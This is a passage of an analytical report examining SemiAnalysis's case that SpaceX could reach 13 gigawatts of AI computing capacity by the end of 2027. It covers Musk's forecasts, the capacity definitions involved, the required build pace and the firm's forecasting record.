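# Can SpaceX reach 13 gigawatts of AI compute by the end of 2027? The SemiAnalysis case examined

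## What are SemiAnalysis, SpaceX's AI business and a gigawatt of compute?

SpaceX is the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded and runs. Since February 2026 it has also owned data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), and it rents much of their capacity to other AI companies. SpaceX reported 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing capacity at the end of September 2026. On October 20 Musk told investors to expect about 13 GW by the end of 2027. The research firm SemiAnalysis called that target possible in *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). It also predicted that SpaceX would become the world's biggest AI cloud, meaning the largest company that rents out AI computing.

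### How a rocket company came to rent out computers

SpaceX got into AI by buying xAI, another of Musk's companies and the developer of the chatbot Grok. xAI had bought X, the social network formerly named Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. SpaceX paid mostly in stock. The terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*.

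The merger with xAI brought SpaceX Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and Colossus II, a group of data centers in Memphis and just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *Musk* (Moss, 2026) reported that Colossus II came online in January, a month before the merger. *SpaceX is reportedly building AI data centers faster than anyone* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed SemiAnalysis's view that SpaceX, which entered the business only this year, may already be its fastest builder. But xAI was building data centers before the merger.

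In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment, which combines the data centers, Grok and X, took in $818 million and lost $2.47 billion. Processor depreciation alone raised its costs by $908 million from a year earlier. Processors lose value whether or not anyone uses them, and Grok's usage was shrinking, according to Moss. Renting the machines out was an obvious remedy. By May SpaceX had agreed to rent all of the first Colossus to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with Grok, and Musk said it was in talks with other companies.

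The effect on revenue was quick. The segment took in $2.56 billion in the second quarter, and SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed $1.6 billion of that to cloud services agreements signed that quarter. About $1.52 billion came from one unnamed customer, which The Decoder took to be Anthropic. In the third quarter the segment, which SpaceX now calls "Super Intelligence", took in $7.56 billion. That was more than the $5.25 billion from the connectivity business, which is mostly the Starlink satellite internet service (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The $7.56 billion includes more than rent, because the segment also contains Grok, X and the coding tool Cursor, whose maker SpaceX agreed to buy for $60 billion.

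SpaceX listed its stock in June 2026, between the first-quarter loss and those two quarterly reports. Outsiders can follow the business because SpaceX, as a public company, has to file quarterly accounts and its executives take questions from analysts on earnings calls.

SpaceX now sells computing power in a market with two established kinds of supplier. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run data centers for their own services as well as for customers. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI processors. SemiAnalysis counts SpaceX as a neocloud. The label fits its rental contracts, but SpaceX also launches rockets and trains its own AI models.

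### What SemiAnalysis is and how it earns money

SemiAnalysis grew out of a newsletter by Dylan Patel, who wrote the November article with two co-authors. In the conference talk *From Fab To Token*, SemiAnalysis employee Nanos says the company now has more than 85 staff and 280,000 newsletter subscribers. Most subscribers read for free, and the minority who pay $500 a year provide a small part of its income. LongPort's *Both Analyst and Investor* puts expected revenue for the year above $100 million, up from $20 million the year before, mostly from research and data sold to companies and investors.

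SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* is its most important product for this report. It is a spreadsheet that covers more than 5,000 data centers, with forecasts to 2032. Cloud companies, makers of chips and electrical equipment, and investors buy it separately from the newsletter. SemiAnalysis also sells an Energy Model, which covers topics such as generator inventory and waiting times for gas turbines. The charts in the SpaceX articles come largely from these products.

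SemiAnalysis tracks the construction of each site through public records and satellite images. Property records and local filings first show that a builder is assembling land and applying for permits. Satellite images then show grading, foundations and steel. To review these images faster, SemiAnalysis uses image-recognition software that it trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite pictures. Once the roof is on, analysts estimate the site's capacity from the size of the cooling plant and the rows of generators outside. Utility filings and documents obtained through public-records requests show when electricity arrives. Finally, the analysts compare the buildings with their estimates of how many processors each company is receiving.

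Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its own data center tracker, also counts cooling units and fans in satellite images to estimate how much computing a site can support. Nearly all the electricity that enters a processor leaves it as heat, so a site's cooling capacity limits how many processors it can run. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists work by both SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, and treats satellite images as an independent check on other records, which vary in accuracy.

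A picture of a roof doesn't show what is underneath it or what a company has ordered, though, so SemiAnalysis also relies on contacts in the supply chain. In June, for example, it told clients that an order for 5 to 10 GW of new capacity in 2027 was circulating among suppliers. Unlike a claim about a building, which anyone with the right image or county record can check, a tip from an unnamed supplier can't be verified outside the firm.

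The November article also promotes SemiAnalysis's paid products. Knuhtsen and colleagues link to the paid models throughout and tell readers that subscribers to the Datacenter Industry Model "knew all of this before anyone else." Only paying readers can see their discussion of likely power supplies, another possible site and future contract prices. Selling these products gives the firm a reason to publish striking forecasts, but also a reason to get them right. Its clients use the numbers to make investment and purchasing decisions, and a bad miss on the industry's most watched builder would hurt the firm's business.

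A profile in The Information describes Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing. Nvidia, the chip company SpaceX's plans depend on, praised SemiAnalysis's benchmark tests on stage at its own conference this year. Days later Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin chips, which he cites as proof of his independence. In its prospectus, SpaceX lists two SemiAnalysis publications among its sources of market data and states that it commissioned none of those sources.

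### How a data center turns power into computing

A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). It measures the rate at which a machine or a city uses electricity. Gigawatt-hours measure an amount of energy, such as how much a battery can store. One gigawatt-hour keeps a 1 GW load running for an hour. By Nanos's rough figures, San Francisco draws less than 1 GW and New York about 9 GW, so SpaceX's target for the end of 2027 exceeds New York's demand.

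A data center gets its electricity from the public grid or from generators on the site. Transformers lower the voltage, switchgear divides the supply among the halls, and battery-backed equipment covers brief interruptions. The electricity then reaches the racks, which are cabinets full of processors. These are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations in parallel. That suits them to both training AI models and inference, which is running the models to answer users' requests.

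AI has changed the racks more than the buildings. Nanos recalled that typical server racks drew 9 kilowatts (kW) earlier in his career. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet about 2.2 meters tall and draws up to 135 kW, according to Stratechery's *The SpaceX IPO and Data Centers in Space*. Air cannot easily carry that much heat away from so small a space, so liquid piped to the racks carries it to chillers or cooling towers.

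A site can't compute anything until all of these parts are ready. It might have a finished hall but no electricity, or a power plant but no processors. Several different capacity figures can therefore be accurate for one site at the same time, and a figure in gigawatts means little unless the speaker says which capacity it measures.

### Nameplate compute, facility power and PUE

SpaceX reports what it calls nameplate compute, which is the number of GPUs in its data centers at the end of a quarter multiplied by their all-in power draw. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the figure in the company's second-quarter report leaves out cooling, power losses and the rest of the building's load. On this measure SpaceX had 1.4 GW at the end of June and 1.7 GW at the end of September. The figure is not part of the audited accounts, and other companies do not report it in the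 same form, so it is most useful for comparing SpaceX's own compute over time.

Nameplate compute is a count of equipment. SpaceX cautioned in its listing documents that the figure "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization," and Moss inferred that some of the GPUs might not yet be running. Actual use can be much lower. Musk claimed 1 GW for Colossus II when it opened in January, but satellite images from that month reportedly showed cooling equipment for about 350 MW.

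Facility power is all the electricity that a data center needs, including cooling and losses. The ratio between facility power and computing power is the site's power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = facility power ÷ computing power

A PUE of 1.15 means the building needs 15% more electricity than its computing load. At that ratio, SpaceX's 1.7 GW of nameplate compute would need about 1.96 GW of electricity with every processor at full draw, and 13 GW would need almost 15 GW. A permit for gas turbines or a contract with a utility has to cover the total, including the extra 15%.

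SemiAnalysis uses its own measure, "critical IT power", which is the power that a building can deliver to computing equipment. It excludes cooling, as nameplate compute does, but includes halls that are still empty, so SemiAnalysis can count capacity at a site before SpaceX can. Musk has also set a separate target of 20 GW of power and cooling infrastructure by the end of 2027, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. That figure describes what the sites could support, whether or not processors are installed.

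### How many processors make a gigawatt

Chip makers sell processors, so testing the target requires converting gigawatts into a number of GPUs. The figures needed are in SemiAnalysis's earlier article on SpaceX, from August. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) puts the cost of renting 1 GW of Nvidia's GB300 systems at around $12 billion a year, at $3 per GPU-hour. Renting one GPU for all 8,760 hours of a year costs $26,280, so $12 billion rents about 457,000 GPUs. That works out to about 2.2 kW per GPU.

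Other published figures lead to different results. Cape Fear Advisors assumed 1.4 to 2.0 kW per processor when it checked Musk's statements about monthly installations. Dividing a rack's power rating by its 72 GPUs gives another estimate.

| Basis | Power per GPU | GPUs per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Rental figures from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | 2.2 kW | 457,000 |
| NVL72 rack at 135 kW, from Stratechery | 1.9 kW | 533,000 |
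| Range used by Cape Fear Advisors | 1.4–2.0 kW | 500,000–714,000 |
| Vera Rubin rack at 190–200 kW, from Nanos | 2.6–2.8 kW | 360,000–379,000 |

The first two rows may differ because they include different things in a gigawatt. Adding 15% for cooling and losses to the rack's 1.9 kW gives almost exactly 2.2 kW, which would mean SemiAnalysis is counting facility power. Network switches and storage outside the racks could also account for the extra 0.3 kW, and the August figures fit either explanation. If a gigawatt of nameplate compute holds 533,000 GB300 processors, SpaceX must buy about 17% more processors per gigawatt than the rental figures imply.

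The last row, however, covers Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation that follows GB300, which SpaceX plans to use for its expansion. Vera Rubin racks also hold 72 GPUs but draw much more power, so SpaceX would need fewer processors to reach the same number of gigawatts.

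## What does the 13 GW target count, and how did it grow?

Musk's 13 GW target counts all the AI computing capacity SpaceX expects to have online at the end of 2027, including the 1.7 GW installed by September 30, 2026. He added 10 GW of new capacity in 2027 to the roughly 3 GW he expects at the end of 2026. Eleven weeks earlier, his forecast for the end of 2027 was lower and much vaguer.

### What Musk said in August

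On SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, on August 4, Musk said he expected over 2 GW of compute at the end of 2026, according to the company's transcript (SpaceX, 2026). He said the total online a year later would "probably" be several times higher, perhaps "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5 gigawatts of compute," which would fit any figure above 7.5 GW. Chief financial officer Bret Johnsen repeated the 2026 figure but gave none for 2027.

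Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked how confident Musk was about permits, chips and turbines. Musk talked about chips and power but not permits. He said SpaceX had a "tentative target" of 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, spread over a series of projects, but he did not expect to reach it. If a quarter of the projects ran late, SpaceX would still have close to 15 GW at its power plants.

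Musk wanted more power and cooling than the processors would need because GPUs cost far more than the equipment around them. Leaving GPUs idle for lack of electricity ties up much more money than building a cooling plant before the GPUs arrive. The 20 GW was therefore a margin against delay, and Musk did not offer it as a forecast of computing capacity.

SemiAnalysis told clients about a large order six weeks before the call, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. After the call, the firm put "10GW in 2027" in the title of its August article. The phrase reduced Musk's loose range to a single number and made a year-end total sound like the amount built in one year.

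### What changed in October

Musk raised his forecasts for both years on the October 20 call. Cape Fear Advisors collected his words in English, and 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026) gives the same numbers in a Chinese translation of his prepared remarks.

| Measure | August 4 | October 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at the end of 2026 | Over 2 GW ("expect") | "Roughly 3 gigawatts," maybe 2.5 to 3 |
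| Compute added in 2027 | No figure | 10 GW ("highly confident") |
| Compute at the end of 2027 | Closer to 10 GW than 5 ("probably," "may") | 13 GW ("surprised" by less) |
| Power and cooling | 20 GW in total by the end of 2027 ("tentative"), with about 15 GW likelier | 20 GW added in 2027 (difficult but not impossible) |
| More than 20 GW of compute in 2027 | Not mentioned | "Non-zero" but "small" possibility |

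Musk's strongest words, "highly confident," applied to the 10 GW that SpaceX would add during 2027. Added to the 2.5 to 3 GW projected for the end of 2026, that makes 12.5 to 13 GW. To reach 13 GW, SpaceX must either finish 2026 at the top of that range or add somewhat more than 10 GW in 2027. Musk nevertheless presented the total as the same forecast.

The power and cooling target also grew, although the figure stayed at 20 GW. In August Musk meant the total online by the end of 2027, but in October he meant capacity added during 2027, on top of what SpaceX already had.

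Even if the earlier forecast is counted as a full 10 GW, the forecast for the end of 2027 rose by 3 GW between the two calls. SpaceX's reported capacity had grown by only 0.3 GW in the third quarter. Musk explained the increase by saying that power, cooling and infrastructure limit AI more than chips do, and that SpaceX can install them faster than anyone else. In August he had named computer memory as the limiting factor. In 金融界's translation of his October remarks, he named only one data center, Colossus II, and didn't say where most of the extra capacity would go.

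None of these figures binds the company. SpaceX's third-quarter earnings release lists the "ability to expand nameplate compute" among its forward-looking statements, the legal label for projections that may turn out wrong.

### What SpaceX has reported

The reported figures for nameplate compute are firmer, although SpaceX alone defines the measure. SpaceX had 0.4 GW at the end of June 2025 and 0.6 GW at the end of September. It reached 1 GW by the end of March 2026, 1.4 GW by June 30 and 1.7 GW by September 30.

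SpaceX's latest release changed the label "nameplate compute draw" to "nameplate compute." Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of this among the definitional changes listed in the release's notes, so the quarterly figures should be comparable unless SpaceX changed the method without listing it.

Johnsen also gave a figure for the end of October, but published transcripts differ on the number. Of the three that Cape Fear Advisors compared, two have 2.2 GW and one has nearly 2 GW. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) also reports his projection as close to 2 GW. The primary record is the recording that SpaceX broadcast on X.

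The lower number fits better with the rest of the call. Musk said SpaceX was bringing about 200,000 GB300 processors online each month, and Cape Fear Advisors estimated that 200,000 to 220,000 of them draw 0.28 to 0.44 GW. Adding one month at that rate to September's 1.7 GW gives about 2.0 to 2.1 GW. Reaching 2.2 GW would have required adding 0.5 GW in October alone, well above the 0.3 GW SpaceX added in the whole third quarter.

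### Three readings of the target

Coverage of the October call uses at least three versions of the target, and they lead to different totals.

As Musk states it, the target is 13 GW online in total at the end of 2027. That total includes the 1.7 GW SpaceX already had, so the company has to add 11.3 GW after September 2026.

Other reports, such as EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026), give only the 10 GW to be added in 2027. The EconoTimes report has no year-end total, and it weakens Musk's "highly confident" to "could." August's "10GW in 2027" was an approximate total that included everything built before 2027, while the October figure covers only that year's additions. Readers who remember the August figure might therefore conclude, wrongly, that nothing had changed.

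SemiAnalysis's version is less clear. Knuhtsen and colleagues write "13GW in 1.5 Years" in their subtitle and "~13GW in 2027" in the text. Adding 13 GW during 2027 alone would bring SpaceX to 15.5 to 16 GW by the end of the year. Adding it over the 18 months from July 2026 to December 2027 would bring the total to 14.4 GW, including the 1.4 GW SpaceX started with.

SemiAnalysis probably means Musk's total, since it introduces the number as SpaceX's own revised estimate. In that case, SpaceX would add 11.6 GW over the 18 months. SemiAnalysis also says the target is about equal to all the data center capacity Google built from 1999 to 2026, but reached "in just 1.5 years." This comparison treats the full 13 GW as new, which overstates the construction by about 12%. It also uses data center capacity, which, unlike nameplate compute, can include empty halls.

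### The pace SpaceX would need

To add 11.3 GW in the 15 months after September 2026, SpaceX would have to average about 0.75 GW a month. That is about seven and a half times the 0.1 GW a month it averaged in the third quarter, the latest reported. The ratio is approximate because SpaceX rounds its capacity to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt.

| Period | Capacity at start and end | Added | Average per month |
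|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to September 2026, reported | 0.6 to 1.7 GW | 1.1 GW | 0.09 GW |
| Second quarter of 2026, reported | 1.0 to 1.4 GW | 0.4 GW | 0.13 GW |
| Third quarter of 2026, reported | 1.4 to 1.7 GW | 0.3 GW | 0.10 GW |
| Fourth quarter of 2026, forecast | 1.7 to 2.5–3 GW | 0.8–1.3 GW | 0.27–0.43 GW |
| All of 2027, to reach 13 GW | 2.5–3 to 13 GW | 10–10.5 GW | 0.83–0.88 GW |

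The 15-month average of 0.75 GW a month understates how fast SpaceX has to build in 2027. At that rate it would have about 4 GW by the end of 2026, but it forecasts 2.5 to 3 GW. To reach 13 GW, it would then have to add 10 to 10.5 GW in 2027, installing each month about half as much computing as it had accumulated by September 2026.

If SpaceX added capacity in the first quarter of 2027 only as fast as it expects to in the last quarter of 2026, it would need to add about 1 GW a month for the rest of the year to reach 13 GW.

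The increase is less extreme as a growth rate. SpaceX's nameplate compute grew by a factor of 2.8 in the year to September 2026, and it would have to grow by a factor of 4.3 to 5.2 in 2027. But a company that starts small can multiply its capacity with a few buildings, and each doubling takes more land, power and chips than the last. The gigawatts added per month are the better test of the 2027 plan, and SpaceX's additions slowed slightly between the second and third quarters.

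The capacity SpaceX reports for December 31, 2026 will be the first useful check. A result near 3 GW would mean that the company had roughly quadrupled its monthly pace in one quarter, and it would still have to double that pace in 2027. A result near 2 GW would meet almost none of Musk's October claims, though it would roughly match his August forecast.

### When could SpaceX say it had reached 13 GW?

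When SpaceX could reach 13 GW depends on whether it counts buildings with power, processors installed in racks, or processors doing paid work.

SpaceX intends to have powered shells, which are finished buildings with electricity and cooling but not necessarily any processors, well ahead of its GPUs. Musk wants to add 20 GW of power and cooling in 2027. At a PUE of 1.15, the 10 to 10.5 GW of computing planned for that year needs about 12 GW of new power. About 8 GW of projects could therefore slip into 2028 without leaving GPUs short of power, but only if the finished power is at the same sites as the GPUs. The August plan would have left no such room, because 13 GW of computing requires almost exactly the 15 GW that Musk then thought likely.

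Each quarter, SpaceX reports the processors it has installed. A GPU installed on December 31, 2027 counts in full, even if it has not yet run a job. Musk's wording is less clear. In August he spoke of compute "online," which suggests working machines, but he did not correct Jonas for repeating the forecast as "nameplate compute." Online and nameplate compute can differ a good deal at a site that is still being fitted out, as Colossus II was in January.

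Paid work starts later still, because SpaceX has to connect and test the machines before a customer can use them. The start date also depends on the contract. In SpaceX's August transcript, Johnsen said customers had signed for $6.7 billion of cloud services in the first weeks of the third quarter but would start using them only in October. Usage would then grow gradually, so even a contract for a whole site would not fill it on the first day.

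SpaceX will also keep some of the processors for itself. Musk told analysts in August to assume that training Grok would take about 10% of SpaceX's compute. In October he announced a training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin processors, due by the end of the second quarter of 2027. At 2.6 to 2.8 kW each, they would draw about 1.2 GW, or roughly 9% of the 13 GW. He also predicted that Grok Bot, an AI assistant that SpaceX is starting to sell to companies as a virtual employee, could eventually use most of SpaceX's compute. Grok Bot might bring in plenty of revenue, but SpaceX couldn't rent out the processors running it. SpaceX could therefore reach 13 GW on schedule and still have much less than that to offer cloud customers.

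## What does SemiAnalysis argue, and on what evidence?

SemiAnalysis supports the 13 GW target mainly by counting. In the November article, Knuhtsen and colleagues total up what SpaceX is building, where it could build next and how much power it has, and they conclude that 13 GW is "possible." They don't set the case out in steps, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. SpaceX may be the fastest data center builder in the world.
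2. It has 3.6 GW under construction at existing and new sites.
3. SemiAnalysis has identified more than 9 GW of SpaceX capacity.
4. Musk has more than 8 GW of power under his management.
5. SpaceX could therefore reach about 13 GW by the end of 2027.

The power premise supports the conclusion less than the others do. Knuhtsen and colleagues mention the 8 GW because it is less than the 9 GW of data center capacity they expect to come online. They add that SpaceX now builds so fast that it often finds a site's power supply partway through construction. They offer this as a sign of speed, but it also means some sites have no settled supply yet. They do not define "under Elon's management," which could cover turbines that SpaceX owns, rents or has only ordered.

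SemiAnalysis looks at Musk's own power supplies because it expects the public grid to provide little extra power soon. One of its analysts said in January that data center developers had asked US grid operators for about a terawatt (1,000 GW) of connections, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a summary of a talk-show interview. The analyst saw onsite gas as the only near-term solution.

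### How the argument changed after August

The August 7 article based its argument more on finances than on sites. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculated that AI companies could earn over $100 billion a year from each gigawatt, and would therefore pay SpaceX very high prices for fast delivery. They argued that this revenue, along with financing from Nvidia, would pay for the construction, and they expected Microsoft to become the largest customer.

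SemiAnalysis based its case for fast construction on SpaceX's earlier speed in Memphis. A building that SpaceX calls MiniHard was on course to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months after its walls started going up, and SemiAnalysis reasoned that SpaceX had time to build many more like it. But SpaceX would still "need to scout all over the country," SemiAnalysis wrote, for places with gas and easy permits. SemiAnalysis believed there were more than enough, but shared its list of candidates only with paying readers.

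Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also used "10 GW" in two ways. In one passage they wrote that SpaceX is "on track to build about 10GW by year-end 2027." In another they asked whether it can build more than 10 GW in 2027 alone, on top of the 2 GW they expected at the end of 2026, for a total of at least 12 GW. 卜 reported the 10 GW as new capacity in *微软缺算力，马斯克补上*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also wrote that Musk was aiming to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027. Musk gave no such figure on the August call, though subtracting 2 GW from his loose range of 7.5 to 10 GW gives a similar range of 5.5 to 8 GW.

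By November SemiAnalysis had better evidence. Knuhtsen and colleagues say many people had called the August estimate impossible, though they don't name any, and they respond by pointing to buildings already under construction. But SemiAnalysis made a weaker claim for the higher number, saying in August that SpaceX was "on track" for about 10 GW and in November that 13 GW was "possible." The free part of the November article doesn't give SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2027, so a reader can't tell from it whether the firm expects 13 GW or only declines to rule it out.

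### What readers can check

The November article is free up to its account of building times, and the rest is for subscribers.

| Premise | What anyone can see | What only paying customers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest builder | Satellite images of Colossus II over time; building times of about four and five months for two projects | The data behind the comparison with other builders |
| 3.6 GW under construction | Images of Colossus II, and of Starbase on October 29 | The capacity estimate for each building |
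| Over 9 GW identified | A chart; a clip of SpaceX representatives talking to county officials in Texas | The model behind the chart; another possible site |
| Over 8 GW of power | A chart | The model behind the chart; the likely power solutions |

The evidence for the 3.6 GW is the easiest to test, because buildings under construction show up in satellite images. Epoch AI publishes its method for estimating the capacity of such buildings, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that SemiAnalysis's model is not public. An outsider can therefore confirm that many of the buildings exist but can't reproduce SemiAnalysis's totals.

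The public evidence for the 9 GW is weaker. In the free text, SemiAnalysis names the Colossus II expansions and Starbase, SpaceX's rocket campus in Texas. It adds that TeraFab, Musk's planned chip factory in Texas, will "likely" have a data center too. The only evidence for TeraFab that non-subscribers can see is the clip of the county meeting, and SemiAnalysis doesn't say there whether TeraFab is part of the 9 GW.

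Some of SemiAnalysis's August reasoning is known secondhand. According to 卜, SemiAnalysis credited SpaceX's speed to several unusual methods. SpaceX installed Chinese-made power modules instead of waiting more than two years for large transformers, and bought turbines on the secondary market, including some originally meant for an Oracle site in New Mexico. These details help explain how SpaceX finished particular buildings so quickly, but they don't show how many it could build at once.

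### Does the conclusion follow?

An identified site may have nothing built on it yet. Hawkins (2026), in *SpaceX Might Build More AI Compute In 18 Months Than Google Has*, reasonably described the 9 GW as "potential capacity" across SpaceX's development sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues also give no completion date for the 9 GW in the free part of their article.

They don't make clear whether the 9 GW includes capacity that is already running. They first mention it right after SpaceX's 13 GW total, which suggests a matching total for all sites. Later they call it power "coming online," which suggests new capacity only. ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* (2026) took it to be the most that all the tracked sites could hold, including Colossus and Starbase. The two readings leave different gaps:

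| Part of the 13 GW | If the 9 GW includes running capacity | If the 9 GW is all new |
|---|---|---|
| Installed by September 30 | 1.7 GW | 1.7 GW |
| Under construction | 3.6 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Identified, not under construction | 3.7 GW | 5.4 GW |
| No identified site | 4.0 GW | 2.3 GW |

These figures are approximate because SpaceX counts processors while SemiAnalysis counts what buildings can support, and some of the 3.6 GW may be in buildings that already hold processors. The last row is the largest the gap could be, since SemiAnalysis writes "more than" 9 GW. But the first two rows are the same on both readings and total 5.3 GW. The other 7.7 GW, nearly 60% of the target, was not yet under construction at the start of November.

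SpaceX could still reach 13 gigawatts in time if it keeps finishing buildings in four or five months, since a project begun in the summer of 2027 might count. But it would need 15 to 17 more buildings the size of MiniHard, and it would have to work on many of them at the same time, with enough crews, turbines and electrical equipment for each. Its record on one building is weak evidence that it can do that.

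SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), published in June, explains why such plans fail and lists the marks of a real project: control of the site, equipment on order, a signed grid connection agreement or construction above ground. The 3.6 GW should qualify on above-ground construction. Non-subscribers can't tell how much of the remaining capacity meets any of these criteria.

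Two of the June examples bear on SpaceX. A developer in New Jersey promised the cloud company Nebius a 50 MW building in four months but took 10 or 11, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. The shell went up quickly, but the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer. Satellite images of new walls could likewise make SpaceX's sites look closer to completion than they are. At Oracle's New Mexico campus, the developers had neither final permits nor a settled choice of turbines. SemiAnalysis had warned clients about the power system in March, and when the gas pipeline also ran into trouble, it pushed its forecast for the site's first power back to 2029. Five months after publishing that account, SemiAnalysis described SpaceX's habit of finding power during construction as evidence of speed.

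SpaceX deserves some of this more generous treatment. It has built large sites quickly more than once, and SemiAnalysis aims most of its June warnings at newcomers. But permits and a missing pipeline delayed Oracle's campus even though it was well funded.

The free argument also has no premise about chips, although SemiAnalysis has repeatedly described them as scarce. In February Dylan Patel predicted that chips would replace power as the main limit on AI by 2027, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026). He reasoned that chip and memory makers had no spare capacity and that new factories take years to build. SemiAnalysis's *To Boldly Go* models a future in which companies overcome many of today's shortages but still find chip production harder to expand than data centers. If Patel was right in February, SpaceX could finish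 every building on SemiAnalysis's list and still fall short of 13 GW.

The scale alone is a reason for caution. The 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* have a total of 15.7 GW of computing power, so SpaceX would need about five-sixths as much on its own. Knuhtsen and colleagues acknowledge that no company has built so much so quickly. Their evidence makes 13 GW conceivable but doesn't justify the "will be" in their headline. The headline's claim also depends on SpaceX renting the capacity out and on what its rivals build.

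### How good is SemiAnalysis's forecasting record?

SemiAnalysis correctly predicted that Colossus II would become a gigawatt site, but it underestimated the gas power there. Its record on dates is harder to judge because it often gave none.

In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) made SemiAnalysis's best-known claim, calling the Memphis site the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World" in *xAI's Colossus 2*. They had counted 119 chillers there, enough to cool about 200 MW. They expected the finished cluster to be training large models early in 2026, and thought xAI would probably secure more than 1.5 GW of gas power. They also considered a large data center in Saudi Arabia likely, with Saudi funding.

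3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that when Colossus II opened in January 2026, an Epoch AI satellite image showed cooling for only about a third of the 1 GW that Musk claimed. By August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated 946 MW of computing power. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that total facility power is typically about 1.3 times computing power, which would put the site at roughly 1.2 GW. Colossus II therefore became a gigawatt data center within a year of the article.

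It is less certain whether Colossus II was the first. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that a site Amazon was building for Anthropic in New Carlisle would pass 1 GW of facility power in January 2026, and that Colossus II would do so in February. The January image suggests that the date for Colossus II was too early as well. Epoch AI later estimated that Colossus II had more computing capacity than either New Carlisle or Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's large site in Texas.

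The gas forecast proved too cautious. ServerNews reported that by November 2026 Colossus II had 89 turbines able to produce about 2.5 GW, although permits allow SpaceX to use only part of that. The Saudi forecast appears to have been wrong, since every site that Knuhtsen and colleagues name in the free part of the November article is in Tennessee, Mississippi or Texas.

SemiAnalysis told clients on June 23, 2026, about an order for 5 to 10 GW, and that tip also held up. Musk's August forecast was consistent with it, and his October plan to add 10 GW matched the top of the range. But such a wide range would have fit many outcomes, and an order shows what SpaceX wants to build, which may be more than it can finish.

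In its more specific September 14 note, SemiAnalysis told clients it had found over 2 GW of new sites at Colossus II and Starbase before any of the data halls rose above ground. Gerke (2026), in *Neues Milliardenprojekt*, also reported that SpaceX was planning an AI data center with its own power plant at Starbase. That report supports the Starbase location but not the 2 GW figure, and it doesn't show that SemiAnalysis found the site first.

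SemiAnalysis has also underestimated SpaceX's near-term growth. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected "only" 2 GW at the end of 2026. SpaceX was at or near that level by the end of October, though transcripts of the earnings call differ on the exact figure. Their revenue forecast has changed more than their capacity forecast. A copy on a news aggregator shows that an early version of the August headline put annualized revenue at $500 billion, while the current version puts it at $300 billion.

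The evidence for SemiAnalysis's wider record is mostly its own account. In the June article, Knuhtsen and colleagues report that they warned clients about delays at a Texas data center before its tenant, CoreWeave, announced earnings, because satellite images had shown several buildings without chillers. This counts in the firm's favor because it shows that the firm doesn't simply repeat builders' schedules. They also cite their forecast that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but in June they could show only that it matched CoreWeave's own guidance. They add that their 2026 forecast for the largest cloud companies' own North American data centers had moved by only about 1% in six months, though a stable forecast can still be wrong.

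SemiAnalysis sent the June 23 and September 14 notes to clients, then publicized them after events matched its predictions. Assessing the firm's record properly would require all its notes, including those it has not publicized.

SpaceX's year-end report should provide a better test of SemiAnalysis's forecast. SemiAnalysis expects Colossus II to grow from 0.4 GW in January to 2.4 GW by the end of 2026, as Hawkins reported. Adding about 0.3 GW for the first Colossus gives 2.7 GW, near the middle of Musk's forecast of 2.5 to 3 GW for the whole company. In August, Epoch AI projected only about 1.5 GW of computing power at Colossus II for the first quarter of 2027. The newest buildings had not yet gone up, and Epoch's estimates were already running below SpaceX's reported figures. The gap between the two projections is still large enough that the report should show which is closer.

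### Who doubts the forecast, and why?

The named critics mostly question whether SpaceX can pay for the capacity and rent it out. They don't dispute SemiAnalysis's count of buildings.

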